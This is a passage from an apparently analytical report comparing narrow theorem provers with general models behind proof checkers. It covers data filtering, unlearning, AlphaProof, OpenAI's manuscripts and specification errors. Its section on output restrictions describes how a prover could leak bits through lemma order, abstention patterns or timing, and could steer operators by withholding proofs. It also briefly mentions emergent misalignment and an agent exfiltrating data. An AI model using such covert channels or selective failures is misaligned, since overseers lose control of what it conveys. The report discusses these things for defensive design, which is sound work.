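The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by *fine-tuning*, which means training a trained model further on a smaller set of text. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of biology text, over ten times as much as models in which the researchers had suppressed the knowledge after training. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly undid the suppression but did not restore the knowledge in the filtered models.

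The cost of fine-tuning is not much protection. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, put the price of one such run at about $50, assuming the attacker already has suitable text. The text may cost more, since the collection that supplied the biology documents and test questions cost over $200,000 to make. Developers who keep a prover on their own computers don't have to worry much about strangers fine-tuning it, but they do have to watch their own later training, because customers' documents can teach the model what the filter kept out.

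A filter also doesn't stop a model from using facts that somebody supplies later. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when given the abstracts. The researchers point out that people who can search for such facts don't need the model to find them. This limitation is therefore less worrying for misuse by people than for the risk that the system itself might manipulate its operators, since a prover with a search engine can look up whatever information about people its developers left out.

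Filtering whole documents discards useful text and misses short dangerous passages. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) tested filtering individual tokens instead, so that an article on a war could stay in the training set without its paragraph on an epidemic. Medicine served as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. With token filtering, the largest model, which had 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. With document filtering, the equivalent fraction was about 1/30. The filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, and token filtering slightly reduced their ability in biology, the neighbouring subject. Both kinds of filter worked better on larger models.

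Filtering depends heavily on accurate labels. Rathi and Radford's best classifier disagreed with their reference labels on 11% of tokens, and when they deliberately added labeling errors, even a small increase made the filter much less effective. Developers can compensate by removing anything even slightly suspicious, but this makes the model worse overall.

Maiwald and colleagues tested filtering on ESM-2, a family of models that read only protein sequences. They trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters on data without viral proteins. The models got worse at predicting viral proteins and stayed about as good on others, and the effect was larger in larger models. Fine-tuning on the missing proteins reversed it for at most about $80, even at 3 billion parameters. The effect also varied a lot between virus families, which the averages hid. When the task was to predict the effects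 of mutations, most of the drop in performance was on retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, and the filter made almost no difference for the influenza family.

*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) handles bad labels differently. During training, text labeled as biology updates only a designated set of parameters, which the developers can later remove. Biology text that lacked the label still mostly changed the same parameters. In a test on Wikipedia, this method removed biology with less damage to other knowledge than filtering did. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) belongs to the same line of work. Maiwald and colleagues explain that the technique can produce two models from one training run, a complete one for trusted users and a reduced one for everybody else. Confining one subject this way is still a much smaller task than confining everything except code, theorem proving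 and translation.

### Keeping only three skills in

Limiting a model to code, proofs and translation is harder than filtering out one subject, because developers have to recognise everything outside those areas, and the model must still be able to learn the three skills from the data that remains. *Deep Ignorance* reported good general scores for models trained on over 90% of the documents, which is weak evidence about how a model trained on a few percent would perform. Testing is also harder, because developers can check for knowledge of hazardous biology with a single exam, but a narrow system would need exams on persuasion, politics, military planning and other subjects they may not think of.

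Training on one kind of data can work, as it did for ESM-2, though the protein sequences it was trained on contain no references to people. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, looked for cases where it fails and built one. Their networks receive a string of bits and must output whether certain positions contain an odd number of 1s. Four easy versions of the puzzle use four positions each, and a hard version uses all sixteen. Suppose the four groups are 1011, 0100, 1110 and 0000, which contain 3, 1, 3 and 0 ones. Three of the groups are odd, so the total, 7, is odd. A network that can already do the easy versions only has to combine their four answers to solve the hard one.

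Of 40 networks trained on the easy and hard versions of the puzzle together, 27 learned the hard one, while none of the 40 trained on the hard version alone did, even after two billion examples. Michaud and colleagues call the puzzle fairly contrived, and note that self-driving cars don't need to learn from a broad collection of text. It isn't clear whether theorem proving is more like the puzzle or like self-driving. If some steps in learning to prove things depend on simpler skills that a model can learn only from broad text, developers who filter the training data strictly will get a prover that is narrow and bad at proofs.

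The opposite problem is that even code teaches a model about human life, as in this invented piece of a pension program:

```
# Widows keep the pension unless they remarry before 60.
def survivor_pension(pension, remarried_at):
    if remarried_at is not None and remarried_at < 60:
        return 0
    return pension / 2
```

A model that reads enough code like this learns that people marry, die, remarry and depend on each other's income. Deleting the comment leaves the names, which reveal nearly as much. Replacing the names with `x1` and `x2` hides more, but then the model can't learn how code relates to what people asked for, which is the skill it needs for translation.

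Documentation can teach a model more about people than code does, because it explains the reasons behind the code. A guide to writing login pages will say that the error message shouldn't reveal whether an account exists, and to explain why, it has to describe how a fraudster would use that information. Training a model to translate requires pairs of texts, such as the requirements for an insulin pump in English and in logic, and the English text describes patients. If developers add ordinary bilingual text, much of it will be parliamentary debates and film subtitles.

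A model may be able to learn a subject from small amounts of text. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early language model, picked up basic French from English documents that contained an occasional French phrase. Drexler, who wanted to control everything a learning system reads, conceded that it may be extraordinarily hard to judge how much a system could infer from samples of informal text. He suggested shrinking each specialized model again after training, until it can do its job but can no longer learn. That would stop it from learning more, but would not remove any knowledge it needs for the job.

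### Cutting a narrow model out of a general one

If a good prover has to start with broad training, its developers can then try to extract the skills they want. In *pruning*, they switch off parts of the network one at a time, measure how much worse it gets at the target task, and delete the parts that matter least. In *distillation*, they train a second network (the student) to reproduce the outputs of the first (the teacher) on material they choose.

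Pruning is harder when skills share neurons. Michaud and colleagues trained small networks on two unrelated families of bit puzzles, then pruned them to keep only one family. In many of the networks, a little extra training brought back some of the other skill. How much came back depended on the random numbers the network had started from. Pruning removed the skill more cleanly when the researchers first trained the network on the family they wanted to keep, with a penalty that pushes whole neurons towards zero unless they are useful. After that, they couldn't recover the unwanted skill at any level of pruning.

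They also pruned Llama-3.2-1B, a general language model from Meta, and trained it briefly on Python code. For a given size and amount of data, the pruned model predicted Python better than a model distilled from a larger Llama or one trained from scratch. But deleting parts at random worked about as well as deleting the ones that seemed least important for Python, so the model doesn't seem to have separate "Python" and "non-Python" neurons, at least none that their method could find. They didn't test what the pruned model could still do outside Python, so their results don't show whether it is narrower than the original or only smaller.

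Michaud and colleagues end by asking whether a large model is a collection of separate skills or relies on a single general method. If the skills are separate, it should be possible to take out a few and leave the rest. If the model relies on a single general method, it may be hard to build a narrow prover that is as strong as a general model.

### Making a model forget

*Unlearning* keeps the whole network and trains it to do badly on unwanted material. One method trains it to treat every possible next token in unwanted text as equally likely, while predicting other text as before. Unlearning is cheap because developers need labels for only a tiny sample of text, but it usually fails. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) report in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* that a few steps of fine-tuning restore what the model had supposedly forgotten. When Rathi and Radford compared unlearning with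 token filtering on their largest models, undoing a leading unlearning method took one-thirteenth as much text as undoing their strictest filter.

Lee and colleagues show why ordinary testing doesn't catch this. They trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English alone. Then they trained the bilingual model to imitate the English one on text in both languages, until their outputs were almost the same. Judged by its outputs, the bilingual model had completely forgotten Korean. Yet when the researchers fine-tuned both models on Korean, the bilingual model learned much faster, because its parameters still held knowledge of the language. A new network trained to imitate the English model had no such knowledge and learned Korean about as slowly as the English model itself.

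This suggests a remedy, which is to unlearn first and then distil the result into a new network. Training a new network is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the old one and repairing it by distillation. Write θ for the parameters after unlearning and *N* for random noise. The student starts from

$$\theta' = (1-\alpha)\,\theta + \alpha\beta N,$$

where α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old network to erase, and β sets the strength of the noise. At α = 0 nothing changes, and at α = 1 and β = 1 the student is a new network. A larger α makes forgotten skills harder to recover and takes more computing power to repair.

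At the method's strongest setting, the forgotten knowledge was as hard to restore as in a model trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, and the method took 60–80% of the computing power. Those tests used small models that were made to forget either Korean or multiplication and division. With Gemma-2-2B, a real language model from Google, the method made knowledge related to weapons harder to recover but lowered the model's score on a broad test of general knowledge by nearly 5%. Other methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect that they didn't repair the model for long enough.

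For a narrow prover, distillation looks more useful than unlearning. To make a model unlearn everything but three skills, developers would need examples of everything else. With distillation, they could train a new student to imitate a general model only on code, proofs and translations. This takes more training than pruning, if the Python results are a guide. But pruning keeps some of the old parameters, and the Korean experiment shows that old parameters can preserve a skill that no longer appears in the outputs. A careful test of any narrow model should therefore include some fine-tuning on the subjects it was meant to exclude. If it learns them much faster than a model never trained on them, it had retained some of that knowledge.

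### Narrow training can have broad effects

Training can change how a model tends to behave as well as what it knows, and the change can extend beyond the subject of the training. Betley and colleagues showed this in a 2025 experiment on *emergent misalignment*, summarised in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They took language models that already behaved well and fine-tuned them on answers containing code with security flaws. The models then wrote insecure code, as expected, but they also gave toxic and otherwise troubling answers to questions unrelated to programming. The effect was strongest in OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-4o and Alibaba's programming model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

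Fine-tuning on secure code didn't have this effect, and neither did fine-tuning on insecure code that the examples presented as educational. Since the educational examples contained the flaws too, the flaws alone can't fully explain the effect. One plausible explanation is that unexplained flaws teach the model to be the sort of assistant that harms its users, and that this carries over to other subjects. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* argues that narrow fine-tuning erodes the good behaviour that earlier training put in place. These explanations are compatible, and both assume a general model, one that has good behaviour to lose or can carry what it learns from code over to other subjects.

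The result is only weak evidence against training a narrow system from scratch, because a prover that had never learned to hold a conversation could hardly give toxic advice in one. It is more relevant to developers who fine-tune a general model on code and proofs and then call it narrow. Such a model keeps most of its old abilities, and its behaviour outside code may be worse than before. This is a practical concern for verification, because a system that looks for flaws needs flawed programs in its training data. The educational version suggests that developers should at least make clear in the training examples why the flaws are there, and then test the model on questions unrelated to code.

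Data filtering probably can't solve this part of the problem. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small share of documents, but not for tendencies such as toxicity, which don't require special facts. Other researchers have found that removing toxic text can make it easier to get bad behaviour from a model.

### Limiting tools and outputs

Developers can also leave the model as it is and restrict its inputs and outputs. They can withhold search engines and network access, erase its memory between tasks, and accept answers only in a fixed format such as a Lean proof. This takes little effort and works with any model, but it's easy to undo by accident, for instance when somebody connects a search tool to make the system more useful.

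The effectiveness of an output restriction depends partly on how much information the outputs can carry. One hundred yes-or-no verdicts carry at most 100 bits, about as much as a dozen typed characters. A 50-kilobyte proof file can hold up to 400,000 bits. A valid proof can carry less, since most files of that size are not valid proofs, but it can still carry a lot. If a proof uses 20 lemmas that can come in any order, their order alone can carry about 61 bits. Before anyone reads the file, a simple program can reduce this capacity by sorting the lemmas, replacing the names and deleting the comments. The checker can then examine the cleaned-up version.

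The strictest option is to release only the verdict, as the theorem oracle in *Super intelligent AIs that don't require alignment* does. Mathematicians then can't learn methods from the proofs or reuse their lemmas, and a programmer whose program is faulty gets no counterexample to show what to fix. Outsiders also can't recheck the result. After the bug in Lean's kernel came to light in July 2026, anyone who had kept a proof could run it through the repaired kernel, which would have been impossible with only the verdict. A reasonable compromise is to store the proofs where several different checkers can read them but people can't.

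Even then, the system can still choose when to give up. With 100 questions and a limit of one silence, there are 101 possible patterns: no silence, or one at any of 100 places. Looser limits allow far more:

| What leaves the system | Most it can convey by its own choices |
|---|---|
| 100 verdicts, at most 1 "gave up" | under 7 bits |
| 100 verdicts, at most 30 "gave up" | about 85 bits |
| 100 verdicts, any number of "gave up" | 100 bits |
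| one 50-kilobyte proof file | 400,000 bits |

For hard problems, only the looser limits are practical.

A count of bits also doesn't measure how much each bit matters. Suppose an operator has two safe designs for a firewall and asks the system to prove that each is safe. If the system proves the second safe but returns no proof for the first, the operator will build the second. Both verdicts appear honest, yet the system has decided which firewall protects the network. The operator can reduce this influence by giving the same questions to a different prover, or by settling on a design before asking.

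All these figures assume that the system can send information out only through the content of its answers. A system that exploits a hardware fault can bypass the answer format altogether. Its response time can also carry information, unless the operator releases every verdict after the same delay.

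## Choosing between a specialised prover and a general model

A *specialised prover* is a system trained mainly to produce formal proofs. Many specialised provers began as general language models and keep most of their general knowledge, so they are not necessarily narrow. A *general model* is trained on broad data and can do many unrelated tasks. It can use Lean much as a programmer does, writing a proof and revising it in response to error messages. Whether it makes sense to build a narrow prover depends partly on whether specialised provers still outperform general models, and by how much.

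### How a prover learns from a checker

One common design treats proving as a single-player game. A position consists of the facts available and the statement still to prove, called the goal. A move is a *tactic*, an instruction such as "split this into two cases". Lean carries out the move and returns either new goals or an error. The player wins when no goals remain.

To prove that *n*² + *n* is even for every whole number *n*, a prover might first call a procedure for linear arithmetic, which fails because *n*² isn't linear. It might then handle even and odd *n* separately. If *n* = 2*k*, the sum is 4*k*² + 2*k*, and if *n* = 2*k* + 1, it is 4*k*² + 6*k* + 2. Both are twice a whole number, so a few more steps finish each case.

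Harder theorems need longer games. With ten sensible moves at each step and a proof of thirty steps, there are 10^30 possible games, so the prover has to guess well. A neural network supplies the guesses, and a search decides how far to follow them. AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's program for chess and Go, gives each move *a* a score and tries the move with the highest one:

$$Q(a) + c\,P(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+N(a)}$$

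*P*(*a*) is the network's probability for move *a*, *N*(*a*) is the number of times the search has tried it, *N* is the total number of tries from this position, and *Q*(*a*) is the move's average result so far. The constant *c* controls how much the search explores. Suppose *c* = 1 and the search has made ten tries. A move with probability 0.6, eight tries and an average result of 0.1 scores about 0.31. A move with probability 0.3, two tries and the same average scores about 0.42. The search therefore tries the second move next, although the network gives the first twice the probability.

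*Reinforcement learning* improves the network's guesses. The prover attempts many problems, Lean accepts some of the proofs, and training makes the network more likely to suggest the moves in those proofs. No person has to grade the proofs, so training can continue for as long as the prover's owners can pay for computers and find new problems.

### AlphaProof

The best-documented specialised prover is Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which Hubert, Mehta and colleagues described in *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (*Nature*, 2025). The developers start with a language model and train it further on mathematics, Lean and code. The model then plays theorem proving as a game, using AlphaZero's method. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a long overview of the field, gives the reward as 1 for a correct proof and 0 for anything else.

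The main obstacle was a shortage of problems, because people had written far too few in Lean. A second network, the formaliser, therefore translated problems from ordinary language, and *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) puts the resulting collection at 80 million. Mistranslations do little harm at this stage. A statement that fails to match the original is still a statement, and AlphaProof can practise on it by proving or refuting it. (The same mistake in a specification would be serious.)

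For the hardest problems, AlphaProof goes through another round of training, using only variants it generates of the target problem. If the target were the claim about *n*² + *n*, the variants might include "*n*² + 3*n* is even" and "*n*³ − *n* is divisible by 6". Solving these makes the network better at the target. DeepMind calls this test-time reinforcement learning, because the learning happens after somebody has posed the problem.

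At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students, AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems, including the hardest in the contest. Together with AlphaGeometry 2, which solved the geometry problem, it reached a silver medallist's score. According to Science Media Centre Spain's *An AI system could win a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad* (2025), this took several days of computation, while the students had two sessions of four and a half hours. People also translated the problems into Lean for AlphaProof.

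AlphaProof is probably the strongest evidence that a system without much general knowledge can prove hard theorems. But a version of Gemini, Google's general model, formalised the problems the prover practised on.

### Seed-Prover, Aristotle and Gauss

Seed-Prover, from the Chinese company ByteDance, writes a whole proof at once instead of searching one tactic at a time. It divides the proof into lemmas (small theorems on the way to the main one), keeps those that Lean accepts, and uses the error messages to rewrite the others. A failed attempt can therefore still produce usable lemmas, while a failed search over single tactics shows little more than that a path was bad. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), a survey, notes that geometry again has its own system, Seed-Geometry.

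Aristotle, from the start-up Harmonic, searches over proof steps as AlphaProof does, but also has a component that works out an argument in ordinary language, breaks it into lemmas and translates those into Lean. The survey describes a similar mix of informal and formal mathematics in Kimina-Prover, which alternates sentences and fragments of Lean in its reasoning, and in DeepSeek-Prover-V2, which is trained on both together. Mixing the two has improved provers, but it has also weakened the case for narrow ones, since so much of the progress has come from reasoning in ordinary language.

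Gauss, from the start-up Math Inc., translates proofs that mathematicians have already found into Lean. According to Lean's news page, it helped formalise the proof of the densest way to pack equal spheres in 24 dimensions. That is a huge amount of careful work, but the idea of the proof came from people. A buyer can learn little from this kind of success about how Gauss would do on an unsolved problem, but may learn quite a lot about how well it translates.

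### General models on the same problems

The 2025 Olympiad allows only a rough comparison, because the specialised provers and the general models produced different kinds of proof. Seed-Prover and Aristotle each proved five of the six problems in Lean. Experimental general models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind also solved five, in ordinary language and within the students' time limit. The general models were faster and didn't need the problems translated into Lean, but people had to grade their proofs, and a grader can overlook a gap that Lean would reject.

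The Putnam competition, a difficult annual exam for North American undergraduates, comes closer to a fair test. *Updates* (gasstationmanager, 2026), by a blogger who works at the start-up Axiom, reports that Axiom's prover solved all 12 problems, with each proof in Lean. ByteDance reported that a later version of Seed-Prover solved 11 of the 12 within nine hours. Numina, a group that develops open tools for mathematical AI, then connected Anthropic's general model Claude Opus 4.5, which had no special training for the purpose, to Lean through an ordinary coding agent and reported 12 of 12 on the 2025 exam. Twelve problems are too few to rank systems that all score 11 or 12, and the teams spent different amounts of time and money. But a coding agent should not have been able to match the specialised provers if specialised training still gave a large advantage.

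By the summer of 2026 the comparison had moved to unsolved problems. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presents ten results, each of which settles a long-standing problem or makes substantial progress on one. They came from an internal version of Astra, the company's next general model. Finding the solutions took tokens worth roughly $2,000 in total, according to OpenAI as quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. People prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model then formalised every argument in Lean. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, takes the figure to be under $2,000 per problem, which would make the total up to ten times higher. He adds that OpenAI hasn't said how much it spent on problems the model failed to solve.

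OpenAI made its next, larger claim in September 2026, when it announced a solution to a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid motion always have well-behaved solutions. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that the argument took 88 hours to develop and 17 to formalise and verify. If those figures are right, formalising and verifying the proof in Lean added about a fifth to the time. For decades, formalising a proof had taken much longer than finding its final form, which was the main reason so few mathematicians did it.

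None of this shows that general models are better provers at an equal budget, because nobody has published such a test. Several of the available comparisons are plainly unfair:

- AlphaProof's Olympiad result dates from 2024 and OpenAI's results from 2026. Two years of progress separate them, and a specialised prover of 2026 with the same computing power might do just as well.
- DeepMind had to attempt the six problems that the contest set. OpenAI chose which of its successes to publish.
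- Days of computation on DeepMind's hardware and dollars at OpenAI's prices measure different things. A price to customers also leaves out the cost of training the model.
- Old competition problems have public solutions, which a general model may have read.

Still, comparisons that favour specialised provers have become hard to find. In late 2026, someone who cares only about capability would probably start with a general model.

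### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased general model, in 372 families of related results. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the company had posed roughly 4,000 problems. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that a result took, on average, about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. If each family answers one problem, the model solved about one problem in eleven. If its failures took as long as its successes, each result would have taken about 32 hours, including the failed attempts.

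OpenAI published Lean proofs for about 42% of the main results, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). The company called the collection raw research data and warned that some results without a formalisation could contain errors.

Within a day of releasing 722 manuscripts, OpenAI withdrew three because of a sign error (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). The error broke an argument in one manuscript, and the other two relied on a construction from it. OpenAI revised another 14 to repair proofs, correct claims and clarify assumptions (Infobae, *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos*, 2026). Had anyone tried to formalise the faulty argument in Lean, the proof checker would have rejected the bad step before two more papers depended on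 it.

The mathematicians who commented made a similar distinction between results that Lean had checked and those it hadn't. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but worries about the majority that Lean hasn't checked. Alex Townsend of Cornell thinks OpenAI should have released the verified results first. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in number theory, his own field, and found seven relevant. Only one of those seven had a Lean proof.

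The release therefore supports pairing a general model with a checker, but mainly for the results that were checked. The same model wrote the verified and unverified papers in a similar style, and a reader can't tell from the prose which ones will prove correct. The release also shows how easily the check gets skipped. OpenAI had the Lean tools, a model that could use them and a strong reason to avoid embarrassment, yet it published more than half of the main results without formal proofs. An organisation that adopts this arrangement has to make the check a condition of release, or people in a hurry will treat it as optional.

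A checked proof also does not establish whether a theorem is interesting, or whether the formal statement matches the one the paper announces. Someone still has to read the statements, which is a lot of work for 722 manuscripts.

### Why ARIA dropped its specialised team

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) made the same choice with public money. Its £59 million programme, Safeguarded AI, started from a thesis that David Dalrymple published in early 2024. He wanted to show that powerful AI could do useful work in areas such as energy grids under mathematical guarantees, with a verified gatekeeper between the AI and the world. The programme had three parts: mathematical tools, machine learning and applications. For the machine-learning part, ARIA set aside £18 million to fund a dedicated team to develop specialised AI that could use the mathematical tools.

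ARIA never chose the team. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, published on 28 November 2025, Dalrymple says that when applications were about to close, he told two colleagues he would more likely than not select nobody. ARIA's chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple quickly agreed, and the chief executive agreed after a call.

His reason was that a dedicated team had become much less valuable since the programme began, because he now expected many of the necessary abilities "to come online soon by default". Over the previous twelve months, every leading general model had been more capable than he had expected by then. Measurements of the last four or five models by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, had also exceeded his expectations. ARIA would instead broaden its mathematical toolkit and let general models use it.

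ARIA then changed the rest of the programme, cancelling the second round of funding for physical applications and turning to cybersecurity, where it considered the need most urgent. ARIA's web page for the programme, *Safeguarded AI*, gives another reason. The original plan had allowed for the possibility that developers would keep high-risk AI from the public and offer something safer in its place, but ARIA concluded that events had shown this hypothesis to be false.

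Dalrymple later became an adviser, and Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, took over as director. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's new thesis of May 2026, confirms that the £18 million went to tools. To show how far general models had come, it cites a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit by itself, which would have taken human engineers an estimated 2 to 17 weeks. Under the thesis, the programme also gives up on timely international agreement about gatekeepers and aims to make society more resilient.

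ARIA's experience is good evidence about timing. Less than two years after publishing the plan, ARIA had funding available and a strong interest in specialised AI, but decided it was better to wait for general models. Results in mathematics in 2026 have largely supported that decision. They are less directly relevant to ARIA's original purpose, which also required models of power grids and other physical systems, and to proving things about programs, which has its own benchmarks.

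The cost of developing a specialised prover is hard to justify. If the prover costs *F* to develop and saves *s* on each proof, it pays for itself after *F*/*s* proofs, which is 180,000 proofs if *F* is £18 million and *s* is £100. General models keep getting better and their prices tend to fall, so *s* shrinks even during development. The prover also needs retraining whenever it falls behind.

But the decision doesn't test the safety argument for narrowness, because ARIA wanted the dedicated team for certain abilities and cancelled it when it expected to get them elsewhere. It didn't compare a prover that knows little about people with one that knows a lot, or establish that general models are safe enough to do this work, which Ammann lists among her open questions. Her approach assumes that AI can help without anyone trusting it blindly, but she writes that how much it can help still depends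 on how aligned and reliable the systems are. She isn't sure whether to assume that leading models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030.

If anything, choosing a specialised prover is now harder to justify. When specialised provers were also the best provers, a developer could build one for its performance and get any safety benefit at no extra cost. Now the safety benefit alone has to justify the cost of building one.

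### Trustless alignment

Christian Szegedy, a pioneer of autoformalization, offers a reason not to worry about this, which he calls "trustless alignment". The word "trustless" is familiar from cryptocurrencies, where strangers can do business because each can check the other's transactions. With AI, people would ask for results in a form that a small program can check, and accept only those that pass. They wouldn't have to find out the model's goals. A misaligned model would then be as useful as an aligned one, since neither could get a false proof accepted.

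This is the idea behind Necula's proof-carrying code, but Szegedy takes it further. He expects AI to translate a large part of mathematics, and eventually much of science and software, into formal language, so that more and more of what people ask of AI can be checked. If he is right, a general model behind a checker may be all anyone needs, and limiting the model's knowledge would be wasted effort.

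Sceptics can object that this isn't alignment, because an aligned AI pursues what people want, including things they forgot to mention. Under the trustless scheme, the AI may have any goals, and people are protected from only one kind of bad output. The need for trust also remains and, as Ammann writes, concentrates in the specifications and the assumptions around them as verification grows.

Another weakness is that the guarantee covers only what goes through the checker. An agent with access to a company's network while it works on a proof can copy the customer database and still submit a correct proof. The scheme therefore also needs a way to contain the model, and more capable models need stronger containment.

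Trustless alignment can also be seen, less favourably, as mostly a way to build stronger AI. AlphaProof's 80 million translated problems were training material. Each newly formalised area gives developers more tasks that can be graded automatically, and Szegedy, a co-founder of Math Inc., is in the business of supplying them. ARIA is open about this. Dalrymple says that AI companies are eager for difficult new tasks to train on, and that ARIA will release its toolkit openly so they can use it to improve their models' formal reasoning. He thinks this benefits both sides, partly because a trusted kernel is much harder to fool during training than a set of tests. Someone who fears general AI may see this as a public agency helping to make it more capable.

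The method removes the need to trust an AI about whether a theorem holds, which is valuable, and it also makes AI better at proving theorems. "Trustless verification" would describe the method more accurately.

### Making the choice

A mixture of the two is also possible, with a general model as the translator and a narrow prover that receives only the formal statement, much as in Drexler's design. Here is how the three arrangements compare as of October 2026:

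| | Narrow prover | General model behind a checker | General translator with narrow prover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | Good on competition problems if AlphaProof is a guide; unproven on research problems | The strongest published results; improves with each new model | Good translation; proofs no better than the narrow prover can manage |
| Cost | High to develop and to keep up to date; possibly low per proof | Little to set up; payment by use | The cost of a narrow prover plus some use of a general model |
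| Exposure to misuse | Can find flaws in software; little help with persuasion or biology | Anything the model can do that the operator fails to block | As for a general model at the translator; as for a narrow one at the prover |
| What people must trust | The specification, the checker and the container | The same, with a container strong enough for a far more capable system; also the model's explanations, if they rely on them | The specification, the checker, both containers and the barrier between the two systems |

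If a general model does the translation and a specialised prover does the proofs, the operators still deal with a general model, but sensitive material can be kept away from it. A power company might give the general model the sentence "no outside connection may open the valve" and give the control software only to the prover, on a computer without a network connection.

The misuse row also depends on who the operator is. Willison mentions that Anthropic spent $100,000 on tokens to have a general model, Claude Mythos Preview, look for weaknesses in cryptography, and that it found some. A narrow prover of the same strength could presumably do much of this too. Where attackers can already use a general model, as ARIA now assumes they can, a company that restricts its own prover only limits what its employees, or someone who breaks into its system, can do with that copy.

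An organisation can compare the systems' ability and cost by running its own test. It could take a hundred theorems of the kind it needs, preferably unpublished ones, give each system the same budget, and count the proofs that Lean accepts. If one system proves 60 and the other 70, the gap could plausibly be due to chance. A gap of 30 would settle the comparison, at least until a new model is released.

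For most people who want verified software today, the general model will do better on this test. Their money is better spent on running it in a good container, with a strict rule that nothing leaves without a checked proof, than on training a prover. A narrow prover makes sense for someone who must keep the code on isolated machines and can accept weaker proofs, or who expects future general models to be too dangerous to run even in a container. People with that expectation can't rely on ordinary customers to fund a narrow prover, because the customers will already have a better tool.

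## Translating a requirement into a formal statement

Someone has to write the requirement as a formal statement before any system can prove it. The kernel can't check this step, because it checks a proof only against the formal statement, not against what people intended. Someone could write a second, more detailed statement and prove that the first follows from it, but a person eventually has to read one of these statements and decide whether it matches the requirement.

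### Sorting a list

Suppose someone wants a program that sorts a list of numbers. The obvious specification is that the output is in order. If the output is *y*, with entries *y*₀, *y*₁ and so on, this means

$$\forall i, j, \quad i < j < \mathrm{length}(y) \;\Rightarrow\; y_i \le y_j.$$

A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this statement, because an empty list has no two entries to compare. So does a program that always returns 1, 2, 3. The kernel would accept a correct proof that either program does.

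The formula never mentions the input, so it can't require the output to have anything to do with it. One might add that the same numbers must occur in both lists. But then a program could turn 2, 1, 2 into 1, 2, which is a serious matter if the numbers are payments. The output has to be a *rearrangement* of the input *x*, so that every number occurs equally often in both:

$$\forall v, \quad \mathrm{count}(v, y) = \mathrm{count}(v, x).$$

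With both conditions, only one output is possible for each input, and it's the sorted list.

*How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a trickier variant, in which the program sorts only the entries at positions 0, 3, 6 and so on, and leaves the rest alone. The list 9, 1, 3, 7, 8, 2, 4 should become 4, 1, 3, 7, 8, 2, 9. The specification has three conditions: the output is a rearrangement of the input, the entries at the other positions don't change, and the entries at the chosen positions are in order. Without the first condition, a program that wrote 0 in all the chosen positions would meet the specification.

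### How specifications go wrong

A specification usually consists of a *precondition*, which limits the inputs, and a *postcondition*, which relates the output to the input. For a sorting program, "the output is in order" is too weak a postcondition. A mistake in the precondition can be just as serious. Someone who wants to assume that a list has no repeats might write that *x*ᵢ differs from *x*ⱼ for all positions *i* and *j*, and forget to exclude the case where *i* equals *j*. No number differs from itself, so only the empty list meets this precondition, and the theorem is true of any program that handles the empty list correctly. Such a theorem is nearly *vacuous*, the logicians' term for a statement whose premises nothing meets.

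A missing precondition has the opposite effect. If the specification for a program that removes the entry at position *k* doesn't require the list to have a position *k*, the specification covers requests that no program can carry out. This is less dangerous, since the prover will fail and somebody will probably look into it.

Definitions can also differ from what a reader expects. Jason Rute gave an example in *Math, Inc, and Gauss discussion*, a chat thread that Poiroux opened in 2025 about Math Inc.'s AI system, Gauss. Someone needs the fact that one half is less than one, and the AI writes `1/2 < 1` in Lean. Unless told otherwise, Lean reads these as whole numbers and rounds the division down, so `1/2` is 0. The theorem is true and has a one-line proof, but it only establishes that 0 is less than 1.

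There is good evidence on how often people make such mistakes. For *CLEVER*, Thakur, Lee and colleagues (2025) had people write Lean specifications for 161 small programming tasks as a benchmark for AI. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, audited these specifications with the help of AI agents and found 80 of them arguably wrong. The benchmark's creators reviewed and accepted every finding.

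In 48 of the 80, the trouble came from the way the writer had expressed the idea in Lean. The most common slip, in 15 tasks, was to write "and" in place of "if … then". For example, "for every *i*, if *i* < *n* then entry *i* is positive" is a sensible requirement. "For every *i*, *i* < *n* and entry *i* is positive" requires every whole number to be less than *n*, so no program can meet it. Another 12 had missing brackets. Suppose a result *r* must be at least 0, and must equal 0 if the list *x* is empty:

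```
0 ≤ r ∧ x = [] → r = 0
```

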